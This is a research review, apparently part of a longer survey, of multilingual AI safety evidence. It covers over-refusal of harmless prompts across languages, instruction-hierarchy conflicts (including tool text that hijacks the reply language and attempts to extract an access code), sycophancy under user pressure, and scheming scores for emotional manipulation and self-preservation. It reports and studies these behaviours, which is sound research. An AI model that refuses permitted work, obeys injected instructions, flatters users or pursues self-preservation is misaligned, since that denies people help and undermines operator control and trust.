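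Removing refusals damaged Gemma. The judge preferred the released version in most comparisons in every language, so the figures in Gemma's column are useful only relative to each other. On a general multilingual exam, the modified version scored 2.5 points lower in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in the five other languages. The larger drop outside English should make the modified version lose more often there, which would hide part of the gap.

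Yoon and colleagues also ran the comparison on ordinary requests with no safety angle. Qwen2.5's average gap fell from 10.9 points to −0.1, and Gemma's fell from 19.3 to 6.2. About a third of Gemma's gap may therefore have nothing to do with sensitive topics. In Chinese, Qwen2.5's gap was larger on ordinary requests, at 7.1 points compared with 5.6. In another check, which kept only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the original gaps shrank to 8.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 13.3 for Gemma.

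For the most direct check, the researchers used no modified models. They trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with 20,000 English safety examples and the other with 20,000 ordinary examples. Refusal of harmless requests due to safety training was again highest in English, at 57.9%, compared with an average of 41.6% in four other languages. This supports the method, but a larger effect in the other languages would have been surprising because the safety data was all in English. The check also covers only the Qwen3 family, where the effect was already largest in English, and not the Gemma and Qwen2.5 results.

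The baseline also depends on refusals working in much the same way across languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the main evidence for this. This limitation matters little for the six languages in the table, because each modified model gave harmful answers at similar rates in all of them, but it would matter for a study of Hausa or Igbo.

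The baseline is enough to conclude that Gemma and Qwen2.5 lose more helpfulness outside English on sensitive but harmless prompts, but not to establish a general rule about language models.

### Other measurements

How often a model refuses harmless requests can vary widely between languages. Neuwinger and colleagues tested an Olmo model on harmless prompts that differ from harmful ones by only a few words. It refused 10.2% of them in Chinese, 44.8% in Arabic and 47.9% in Czech. After multilingual safety training, Apertus and Llama models refused almost none of these prompts in most languages, including some absent from the training. In Basque, for instance, Llama's refusal rate fell from 22.0% to 4.9%. The training data came from templates, so the improvement may be smaller on requests from real users.

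*IndicSafe* (2026) reports that, among South Asian languages, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Qwen and Llama models refused roughly 22% to 33% in most languages, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the fewest. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that the older Llama 2 models also differed by language, generally refusing more harmless prompts in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French.

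Results for African languages depend heavily on the prompts. Models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts in *TukaBench*, with no clear difference between English and African languages. The paper suggests that they reacted to alarming words and missed the meaning of the sentence. Irrelevant or incoherent replies were more common in the African languages, so their speakers still got less help. By contrast, Azime and colleagues found that models rarely refused safe prompts in any of ten African languages. Aziz and colleagues found that models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, much lower than the rate for harmful requests, so the models were not refusing at random.

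Models sometimes refuse harmless requests in English that they answer in another language. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English and none in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". Gemini refused none in either language. *ROK-FORTRESS* found that GPT-5.2 does keep limits outside English, so the most likely explanation is that it had learned to avoid particular English phrases.

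Few developers test for over-refusal in each language with prompts that native speakers have improved. Cohere does so in *Command A* (2025), where multilingual annotators refined translated prompts and added more natural ones. In five of nine languages, no model in the comparison beat Command A on both safety and over-refusal.

### Where people disagree about the boundary

All these rates depend on somebody deciding which requests are harmless, and people from different places may decide differently.

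Some apparent disagreements over what to refuse are only mistakes about language. "Negro" is the ordinary Spanish word for black, and a common Chinese filler word sounds like an English racial slur. A model that refuses to translate a Spanish sentence about a black car has misread the sentence, so its policy doesn't need to change. Prompts about caste are a harder case. In *IndicSafe*, prompts about caste stereotypes, gender discrimination and election rumours drew some of the most divided judgments across models and languages, ranging from safe to refused.

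Laws differ too, but the language of a request doesn't reliably show which law applies. Adults can buy cannabis legally in Canada but face severe penalties for it in Singapore, and English is an official language in both. Even within one country, people disagree about advice that makes illegal drug use less dangerous. Anthropic's strict grading flagged many answers from Fable 5.1 that gave such advice, although they discouraged drug use, while some public health services give similar advice.

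Graders can also disagree about whether a model refused at all. In Japanese, "that would be a little difficult" is a common way to say no, and a grader that reads it literally could record it as agreement. The opposite error is also possible. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a Kazakh test that includes prompts about young people's problems, used keywords to detect refusals and counted safety warnings and referrals to support services as refusals. A sympathetic answer that ends with a helpline number could therefore count as a refusal. The paper notes that low refusal rates on family problems (5.5%) and school pressure (8.8%) may reflect good advice, since many of those prompts asked for help.

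For the gravest harms, there is a strong case for holding one boundary everywhere rather than following local norms. Instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in Lao as in English, and they can be translated for use in other countries. Following local norms can also mean following whatever a government wants. Thai law punishes insults to the monarchy with up to 15 years in prison, and a model that followed it would refuse political questions from Thai speakers who live abroad. A 2026 study by Pan and Xu, which *PowerBench* cites, found that Chinese-made models decline questions on China's politics more often when users write in Chinese than when they write in English. On *PowerBench*'s own requests, which avoid that subject, 22 models refused about as often in Chinese as they did on average across eight languages.

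Defenders of local boundaries can reply that a supposedly universal boundary usually reflects the views of the company that wrote it. An American developer may never have thought about caste insults, and a business in Singapore has to obey Singapore's drug laws whatever the developer thinks of them.

It is probably better for a model to apply the same rules in every language, using local knowledge of what words mean and which acts cause harm. Where the law matters, the business or the user can tell the model which country is involved, so it needn't infer this from the language. This doesn't settle how to handle political speech, because the local rules on it may themselves be harmful.

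A test that translates one set of prompts and keeps the English labels applies the same boundary between harmful and harmless requests everywhere. If a developer has deliberately chosen a stricter boundary for one country, the test will count the difference as over-refusal. Testers can avoid this by having local reviewers mark the disputed prompts and reporting the results for those prompts separately.

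## Which instruction a model obeys when two conflict

A business that needs stricter limits than the model's developer set can write them into the system prompt. These limits only help if the model follows them when a customer asks for something else, perhaps in another language. Most multilingual tests measure whether a model can follow an instruction, and far fewer test whether it can disregard one because a higher-ranked source forbids it.

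### Following an instruction and setting one aside

The instruction hierarchy ranks the system prompt above the user, and the user above text returned by tools, such as a web page the model has opened. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed it by analogy with operating systems, which give some programs more privileges than others. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it had full privileges, so text from a stranger's web page could redirect them.

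Users can still override some of a model's rules despite their lower rank. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that users and businesses can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. The policy against abuse is a default, so the model should generally comply when a user asks to be roasted.

Suppose a train company instructs its assistant, in an English system prompt, never to promise a refund. A customer writes in Hindi about a cancelled train and tells the assistant to promise her money back. A good reply helps her with the cancelled train without promising a refund. Skill in Hindi helps the model understand her message and follow most of it, but could make it harder to set aside the demand for a refund, because the model has to understand the demand to obey it.

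### Tests with a single instruction

Most tests of instruction following derive from IFEval, an English collection of prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "answer in three paragraphs". *Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended it to eight languages and three-turn conversations. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 85.6% in English and 83.5% in Russian on the first turn, but 77.3% and 53.1% on the third, so the gap grew from 2 points to 24. The model is old, but the result is a good reason to be wary of tests that stop after one message.

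*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow instructions in French, Spanish and Japanese. Native speakers prepared the prompts, which include rules that only make sense in those languages. Eight models scored between 78% and 93% in French and Spanish, but between 62% and 77% in Japanese. They did worst on rules about letters and scripts. When told to avoid katakana, one of the Japanese scripts, they succeeded 14.3% of the time on average, and they never produced the required number of ñs in Spanish. These failures are weak evidence of poor comprehension, since a model can understand such a rule and still miscount letters.

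In *Marco-Bench-MIF*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models in 30 languages and found an accuracy gap of 25 to 35 points between high- and low-resource languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, scored 90.3% in English and 62.3% in Yoruba. Machine-translated prompts understated accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with prompts adapted by people, so some of the gap in a machine-translated test may come from the translation.

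*XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between languages. It tested each model on the same instructions in six languages, split each instruction into separate requirements, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answer met each one. The table gives the share of requirements met.

| Requirements met (%) | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
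| GPT-4o | 93.6 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.1 | 81.3 | 76.1 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.7 | 83.4 | 80.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 90.5 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 87.8 | 87.4 | 59.6 | 10.0 |

GPT-4o's scores are steady, but the gap between languages is larger on whole instructions. It met every requirement of an instruction 76.9% of the time in English and 65.6% of the time in Swahili.

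Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 95.0% in English and 92.8% in Hindi, while the older Llama-3.1-70B scored 88.5% and 71.0%. *IFMTBench* (2026) keeps the translation task the same and changes only the language of the instructions. A typical model's best and worst languages were about 0.05 apart on the paper's instruction-following score, and the gap was much smaller in larger models.

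The train company can't tell from any of this whether its refund rule will hold. He et al. even removed conversations with contradictory instructions, which was sensible for their purpose because a model can't follow both.

### How XIH-Bench creates a conflict

Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, built a test called XIH-Bench out of such contradictions. It sets the system prompt against the user, the system prompt against tool text, and the user against tool text. Each of the two instructions can be in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi or Chinese, which gives 36 combinations. The conflicts come from four domains:

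- Format: the higher-ranked instruction might ask for exactly three bullet points and the lower-ranked one for five numbered points. A program checks the result.
- Task: the higher-ranked instruction asks for a Korean translation of a passage, and the lower-ranked one asks a question about the passage. The model passes if its output overlaps enough with a reference translation.
- Access: the model may write "Access Granted" only if it receives a secret code, and the lower-ranked text tries to get those words without the code. The model also fails if it reveals the code or repeats much of its secret instructions.
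- Persona: the two instructions assign different identities, and the model has to introduce itself. GPT-5-mini judges which identity it adopted.

Three of the domains have 100 items for each of the 36 language combinations and each of the 3 pairs of sources, with and without a conflict, which makes 21,600 items per domain. The access domain has 14,094, because its version without a conflict contains no lower-ranked instruction that could change language. The total is 78,894.

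Moon and colleagues score each model with the hierarchy compliance rate:

hierarchy compliance rate = (score with the conflicting instruction) ÷ (score without it).

If a model scores 80 when it is given only the higher-ranked instruction and 52 when a lower-ranked one contradicts it, the rate is 52 ÷ 80, or 0.65. A weaker model that drops from 40 to 26 also gets 0.65. The division removes most of the difference in how well models follow a single instruction and leaves the loss due to the conflict. A high rate doesn't mean a model is reliable, since one that scores 30 without a conflict and 27 with one gets 0.90.

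### Compliance by language and position

Moon and colleagues tested 13 models from five families. The table gives the average compliance rate, as a percentage, for English and Hindi. "English over Hindi" means the higher-ranked instruction is in English and the lower-ranked one is in Hindi.

| | System over user | System over tool text | User over tool text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English over English | 45.9 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
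| English over Hindi | 52.4 | 65.6 | 64.8 |
| Hindi over English | 41.0 | 51.1 | 59.7 |
| Hindi over Hindi | 42.1 | 57.0 | 55.9 |

The train company's arrangement, with an English system prompt and a customer writing in Hindi, has the highest compliance of the four in the first column. If the company translated its system prompt into Hindi, average compliance would fall from 52.4% to 42.1%. But the effect depends on the model. GPT-5-mini's rate would fall from 83.4% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's would stay at about 34%.

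The next table averages over all three pairs of sources and the languages of the other instruction. A high figure in the last three columns means the model readily sets aside lower-ranked instructions in that language.

| Compliance (%) | English higher | Hindi higher | Chinese higher | English lower | Hindi lower | Chinese lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 96.6 | 96.8 |
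| GPT-5-mini | 91.9 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 84.6 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 59.7 | 55.7 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.5 | 54.5 | 47.1 | 50.9 | 54.4 | 42.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 46.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 25.2 | 18.7 | 27.5 | 19.9 |

GPT-5 obeys the higher-ranked instruction more than 95% of the time on average in each of the six languages, whether that language is used for the higher-ranked or the lower-ranked instruction. Its lowest rate for a single pair of languages was 88.8%, with a Chinese system prompt and a Spanish user message. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranges from 71.0% when the higher-ranked instruction is in English to 55.7% when it is in Chinese.

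In the access domain, which is the closest to a real security limit, the six models in the table followed the higher-ranked instruction best when it was in Hindi (54.0%, against 50.2% for English). The averages over all four domains may therefore not apply to a business that wants to protect a password.

The test covers six languages that many models officially support, so it can't show what happens in Yoruba or Lao. Most items have a single turn, and the *Multi-IF* results suggest that longer conversations could widen the differences. GPT-5.2 translated the prompts in three of the four domains. Moon and colleagues reviewed the translations by hand, but small errors may remain. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and the GPT models ran at low reasoning effort.

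### Why skill can weaken control

Getting better at a language can make a model less likely to obey the system prompt, because it understands more of the text that it shouldn't act on. Greater skill can raise the number of harmful answers for the same reason. Suppose a model always obeys the system prompt when it can't understand a conflicting Hindi message, and obeys it 60% of the time when it can. If its Hindi improves so that it understands 90% of such messages instead of 50%, its obedience falls from 80% to 64%, even though the way it ranks instructions hasn't changed.

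The results for English fit this account in five of the 13 models: GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the two smaller Llamas. In each, compliance was best when the higher-ranked instruction was in English and worst when the lower-ranked one was.

Larger models can be better at following instructions without being better at ranking them. In the tests by Jayakumar and colleagues, Hindi scores rose from 42.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 53.6% for the 8-billion and 71.0% for the 70-billion version. The same three models' average compliance rates on XIH-Bench were about 50%, 51% and 51%. Compliance in the Qwen family fell from about 36% to 21% as model size grew from 4 to 30 billion parameters, while in the GPT family it rose from about 82% for GPT-5-nano to 97% for GPT-5. Size alone evidently doesn't make a model good at ranking instructions. OpenAI's models may do better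 because its researchers were early to train models on the instruction hierarchy.

Moon and colleagues also claim that instructions in a model's favoured languages are unusually hard to override. They point to Chinese in Qwen3-30B and to German, Spanish and French in Mistral Small. When the higher-ranked instruction was in a favoured language, compliance was 25.2% higher for Qwen and 17.3% higher for Mistral, relative to the other languages. It was 6.0% lower for Qwen and 9.5% lower for Mistral when the lower-ranked instruction was in a favoured language.

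The second pair of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures depend on Hindi. Qwen3-30B's rate was 27.5% when the lower-ranked instruction was in Hindi, which raises the average that Moon and colleagues compare with Chinese. English and Spanish were both slightly harder for Qwen to override than Chinese. The difference in Mistral Small also disappears if Hindi is left out. These results show that Hindi instructions are easy for both models to override, but they are little evidence that instructions in the favoured languages are hard to override.

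Specialization doesn't predict two cases in the fuller results. In both of the smaller Mistral models, compliance with the higher-ranked instruction was best when that instruction was in Chinese and worst when the lower-ranked one was. Moon and colleagues attribute the same pattern in Qwen to its Chinese training. Llama-3.1-70B had the most trouble overriding lower-ranked instructions in Chinese, although Chinese was also its weakest language for higher-ranked instructions and isn't one that Meta officially supports. Skill in a language can make a lower-ranked instruction harder to set aside, but something else must be involved in these models.

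### Do two languages help a model tell the sources apart?

Models complied more often when the two instructions were in different languages. Compliance rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and it rose in 12 of the 13 models. After controlling for the model, the domain, the pair of sources and the language in each position, the gain was 2.4 points (95% interval 2.0 to 2.8). It was largest for format conflicts, at 4.1 points, and there was no clear gain for persona conflicts or for the GPT family.

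The gain also varied widely around the average, depending on which two sources conflicted. Calculated from the published tables, it was 6.2 points when the user conflicted with tool text, but only 1.3 points for the system prompt against tool text and 1.6 for the system prompt against the user. The train company can therefore expect little benefit from the change of language itself. Most of its advantage comes from having the system prompt in English and the customer's message in Hindi, rather than the reverse.

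Moon and colleagues hypothesize that a change of language helps a model keep the two instructions separate. This is somewhat plausible. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states a common diagnosis, that models lack any mechanism for telling instructions from data. Moon and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted conflicting instructions better after researchers labeled the source of each piece of text in the input. A change of language could act as a crude label of this kind.

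If so, models that already rank instructions well should gain least, and they did. The relative gain was under 1% for the GPT family and about 16% for Mistral's. But GPT-5 already scores so close to 100% that it has little room to improve, whatever the mechanism.

The gain wasn't larger when the languages looked more different, though the hypothesis might predict that it would be. English and Chinese share neither a script nor much vocabulary, yet the gain for that pair was 2.2 points, compared with at least 2.6 for Spanish and French. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that any change of language is enough of a label and that a bigger contrast adds nothing.

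A third result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which implies that the label should help most where models are worst at keeping the sources apart. When both instructions were in the same language, compliance was lowest when the system prompt conflicted with the user (43.9%) and highest when the user conflicted with tool text (55.7%). Yet using a second language raised compliance much more in the conflict between user and tool text. Low compliance may have another cause, however, because a model can tell two sources apart and still rank them wrongly.

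There is some evidence that a model can be capable of obeying the system prompt and still usually obey the user instead. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined conflicts between system prompts and users over formatting, wording and style. Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed the user, but the researchers could predict from its internal activations which instruction it would follow. When they shifted those activations, obedience to the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The experiment covered only four conflicts in one model, which is a narrow basis for a general theory.

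A simpler explanation for the gain is that switching between languages may make an instruction a little harder to carry out. Jayakumar and colleagues found that instruction-following fell 28 points from all-English prompts when a Hindi prompt asked for an answer in English, compared with 11 to 16 points for other kinds of instruction. If a lower-ranked instruction in a second language is also harder to carry out, models would obey the higher-ranked one more often even if they were no better at telling the sources apart.

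Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding clear source labels to half of the same conflicts and comparing the gain from a second language with and without the labels. If the second language works as a label, the gain should be smaller when a better label is present. If it works by making the lower-ranked instruction harder to carry out, the gain should be about the same either way.

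### Newer models and a possible cause

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, some newer than any in XIH-Bench. GPT 5.4 followed the system prompt over the user in 98.3% of cases and the user over tool text in 97.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100% on the same two measures, and the large open model Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4% and 5.4%. These are plain pass rates, not ratios like the hierarchy compliance rate. Dividing them by the pass rates on versions without a conflict would change little for most models, which passed nearly all of those versions.

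Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both tests. On conflicts between the user and tool text, it scored 90.6% on *IH-Benchmark* and about 90% on XIH-Bench. On conflicts between the system prompt and the user, it scored 91.3% on *IH-Benchmark* and about 29% on XIH-Bench. That gap of more than 60 points is far larger than any difference between languages within XIH-Bench.

In the test by McCauley and colleagues, Claude kept to 88.8% of the system prompt's format rules, so the whole reason can't be that it treats such rules as defaults the user may change. The wording of the rules probably matters. When McCauley and colleagues strengthened the system prompt, partly by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The train company would probably gain more from adding such an instruction than from any choice of language. Because of this effect of wording,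 XIH-Bench is better evidence about differences between languages than about how often a given model disobeys its system prompt.

McCauley and colleagues varied the wording of the competing instructions but not their language, so they can't show whether differences between languages persist in the newest models. They did find that when text from a tool told a model to reply in a different language, models resisted only 45.9% of the time on average. A Hindi speaker who doesn't read English could ask an assistant to summarise a web page and get a summary she can't read, because a sentence in the page told the assistant to reply in English.

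Some of these failures may begin in training. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested judge models on pairs of answers, one following the system prompt and the other the user. The judges tended to prefer the answer that followed the user, and on one collection full of such conflicts, most scored significantly below chance. A developer who used these judges to choose the better answer in preference training would teach the model to rank the user above the system prompt. No experiment has yet traced a particular model's failures to its judge. But developers have few human raters for most languages and may rely more on judge models in those languages, so the same mistake could do more damage outside English.

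## Deception, flattery and false statements

A judge model that favours the user's side can teach a chat model which instruction to obey, and can also teach it to agree with users who have their facts wrong. It is hard to measure whether this makes the model tell more falsehoods in Basque or Vietnamese than in English, because false answers can have different causes.

### Error, sycophancy or deception?

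Suppose someone asks an assistant in Basque what happens if you cut an earthworm in half. Many people wrongly believe that both halves grow into new worms. If the assistant repeats this because it never learned the facts, or learned them in English and can't retrieve them in Basque, it has made an error. If it knows the facts but agrees with a user who insists that both halves live, it is being sycophantic. If it knows the facts but misleads customers because a shop that sells worms as bait told it to, it is being deceptive.

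One false answer isn't enough to tell which of these happened. A tester can find out by asking the model the same question in Basque under three conditions, each in a new conversation.

| Neutral question | User insists on the falsehood | Model has a reason to mislead | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | False answer | False answer | Error |
| True answer | False answer | True answer | Sycophancy |
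| True answer | True answer | False answer | Deception |

The neutral question has to be in Basque, because a correct answer in English doesn't show that the model can use the same knowledge in Basque. The tester also needs to ask it more than once. If the model's answers vary at random and 70% are correct, then 30% of its correct first answers will be followed by a wrong one even without pressure. Only a rate of change above 30% is evidence of sycophancy or deception.

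Sycophancy and deception overlap, since a model that has the correct information but agrees with a mistaken user is also misleading that user. Separating them is still useful because sycophancy leaves the user with a false belief they already had, while deception can give them a new one.

### False answers to neutral questions

*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models, six of them trained to chat, on neutral questions in five languages. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that invite common misconceptions, and professional translators put them into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. A judge model rated 76.5% of the chat models' answers truthful in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque.

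Calvo Figueras and colleagues write that the differences were smaller than they had expected, which is fair for Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and for the multiple-choice version of the test, on which the chat models averaged 57.7 in English and 51.7 in Basque. But a fall of 21 points in written answers is not small, and some models did much worse than the average. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 71.0% in English to 40.6% in Basque, whereas Gemma-2-27B fell from 84.0% to 73.1%.

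The six models without chat training scored higher in Galician (54.1%) than in English (46.3%) because they more often replied with something like "I have no comment", which the test counts as truthful. In Basque they rarely avoided the question and often repeated the misconception. When asked about the earthworm, all of them answered that two new worms would form. Empty answers can therefore inflate a truthfulness score, just as incomprehension can inflate a safety score.

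Models also make up more material in languages with less text. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) measured how often models make fluent statements that contradict or go beyond a text they were given. The rates were higher in Icelandic than in English, German or Danish. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, made at least one such statement in up to 60% of its answers, while larger models generally made fewer.

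A model that knows little in a language can still be honest by admitting it. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of this in 12 languages, among them Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian and Korean. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, and the model has to answer in that language without looking anything up. Anthropic's main measure is

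net score = share of correct answers − share of incorrect answers.

A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A model that gets 40% right and 40% wrong scores zero, while one that gets 30% right and 10% wrong, and says it is unsure about the rest, scores 20 points. With reasoning before it answered, Opus 4.6 had the highest net score of the Claude models compared. When Anthropic had it reason longer, it gave more correct answers, but its net score fell slightly.

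Anthropic pools the 12 languages, so the result can't show whether the model guesses more in Hindi than in German. Even separate scores would be hard to compare, because each language has its own questions. Anthropic repeated the test for Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that system card, the model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and was unsure about 55.2%. That leaves 32.7% correct and a net score of about 21 points. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a factual test but no multilingual version.

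### Agreeing with the user

*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2026) comes closest to the sycophancy test described above. Three models answered multiple-choice questions in six languages, first with neutral wording and then under one of four kinds of pressure. For example, the user might say that the answer was wrong, that most people disagreed with it, or that it would mean a lot if the model reconsidered. The table shows the results for 100 TruthfulQA questions. The "gave way" rows count only questions that the model had first answered correctly.

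| | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct at first (%) | 56 | 50 | 47 | 57 | 40 | 37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gave way (%) | 51.3 | 45.7 | 46.5 | 52.6 | 48.1 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correct at first (%) | 70 | 65 | 61 | 63 | 63 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gave way (%) | 64.3 | 30.0 | 45.9 | 39.3 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, correct at first (%) | 79 | 77 | 80 | 73 | 77 | 76 |
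| GPT-5.4 mini, gave way (%) | 25.6 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 16.4 | 20.5 | 23.0 |

Qwen's knowledge was strongest in English, yet it gave way there six times as often as in Japanese. Refusals usually show the reverse pattern. Preference training may explain the difference, since researchers widely blame sycophancy on human raters rewarding agreeable answers during that training. If most of Qwen's preference training was in English and carried over weakly to Japanese, it may have produced both less flattery and less safety in Japanese. Pokharel and Agrawal didn't test this explanation. Llama showed a weaker version of Qwen's pattern, giving way slightly more in Russian and English, its two best languages in the table, than in the other four. GPT-5.4 mini had the most knowledge of the three models and gave way least, and its rates varied far less between languages than Qwen's.

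The "gave way" figures probably overstate sycophancy in Llama, the weakest model. On a second set of questions, from Global MMLU, it answered 50.2% correctly. If it guessed at random among four options whenever it didn't know, about a third of its correct answers were luck, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Dropping a lucky guess when someone objects is less sycophantic than abandoning an answer the model knows. None of the four kinds of pressure simply repeated the question, so the study didn't measure how often the answers would have changed without pressure.

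Comparing each model's neutral answer with its later one shows how often it abandoned a correct answer, which a count of changed answers does not. Llama changed its answer in 64.6% of all TruthfulQA trials and Qwen in 52.1% of the Global MMLU trials, but Qwen dropped a correct answer in 28.2% of its trials and Llama in 23.4%. Many of Llama's apparently sycophantic changes were switches away from a wrong answer. Across the three models, 40% to 45% of switches away from a wrong answer ended on the correct one, so the pressure sometimes helped.

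The difference also affects which remedy is worth trying. Telling Llama to put accuracy above agreement made it give way slightly more often on TruthfulQA. Asking Qwen to translate the question into English and reason there cut the rate at which it gave way by 26.7 percentage points, and asking it only to reason step by step cut the rate by 24.9. Most of the reduction probably came from the reasoning rather than the translation, because Qwen gave way most in English.

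All six of these languages have plenty of text. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (June 2026) extends the question to 38 languages and six open models, with 4,950 prompts per language. In each prompt, a user states an opinion or a plan and invites agreement. For example, one user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks whether taxation isn't basically theft. The researchers prepared one reply that agreed and one that didn't, rather than having the models write their own, and calculated which reply the model gave a higher probability, averaged per token. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply was more probable.

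| Sycophancy rate (%) | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 |

The researchers chose this method so that bad grammar couldn't affect the results. It achieves that, but poor reading comprehension can still affect them. A model that couldn't read Lao at all would choose between the replies at random and pick the agreeing one about half the time. As languages get scarcer, the rates for Llama, Qwen and Gemma rise towards 50% without reaching it, which is what would happen if the models understood less and less of the text.

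If the rise between the first and last columns came only from models choosing at random when they didn't understand a prompt, Llama would have to be doing so on about 43% of the prompts in the five scarcest languages, and Qwen on about 80%. Both figures are plausible, because the small open models that Nawal and colleagues tested failed to summarise between 52% and 90% of requests in lower-resource languages.

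Chance can't explain all of the agreement, since three models agreed more than 50% of the time, and several agreed more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. The models could be sycophantic, or a model that reads a language poorly might find a reply more probable when it repeats words from the prompt. The gap between the first and last columns was also about the same for harmless and dangerous topics (18.2 and 19.8 points for Qwen). The researchers conclude that safety training gives speakers of these languages no extra protection on dangerous topics. But failing to understand the language would also affect all topics equally, so a neutral comprehension question for each prompt would have been valuable.

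Gemma and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Eleven of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, and the researchers say both models have vocabularies and training suited to such languages. But Sarvam-M's rate nearly tripled in the five lowest-resource languages, even though two of them, Assamese and Odia, are Indian.

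Opinions are harder to test because they have no correct answer. Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, gave three older commercial models 353 opinions on abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of them in Arabic, 18% in English and 10% in Portuguese. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 35% in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese. A shortage of text can't explain that difference, because the two languages are closely related and both have a great deal of it.

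These large differences may not be differences in sycophancy. The prompts attributed each opinion to "one of my friends" and asked for the model's own stance, and a model may agree with an opinion because it already leans that way. In Arabic, Gemini agreed with 126 opinions, disagreed with 195 and stayed neutral on only 32, which looks more like a tendency to take sides than sycophancy. Pairing each opinion with its opposite would help distinguish sycophancy from the model's own leanings, because only a sycophantic model would agree with both.

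### One study of deception in six languages

There is far less evidence on how deception varies across languages than on how refusal does. Single studies of refusal have covered as many as 61 model configurations or 79 languages. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026), the most direct study of deception, covers one model in six languages. Scheming here means covertly pursuing other goals while pretending to be aligned.

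Truong and colleagues used Petri, an open-source auditing program. An auditor model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) receives a scenario, plays the user over several turns, and invents tools and their outputs to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) then scores the conversation for each behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more of it. The researchers had the scenarios and the auditor's instructions translated into each language, and told the tested model, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, to reply only in that language. They chose five behaviours as most representative of scheming.

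| Average score (1–10) | Chinese | English | Spanish | Arabic | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional manipulation | 1.889 | 1.611 | 2.556 | 2.611 | 2.278 | 2.833 |
| Self-preservation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.400 | 1.000 | 2.599 | 4.400 |
| Bias in the model's own favour | 2.250 | 1.750 | 1.582 | 2.833 | 1.582 | 2.666 |
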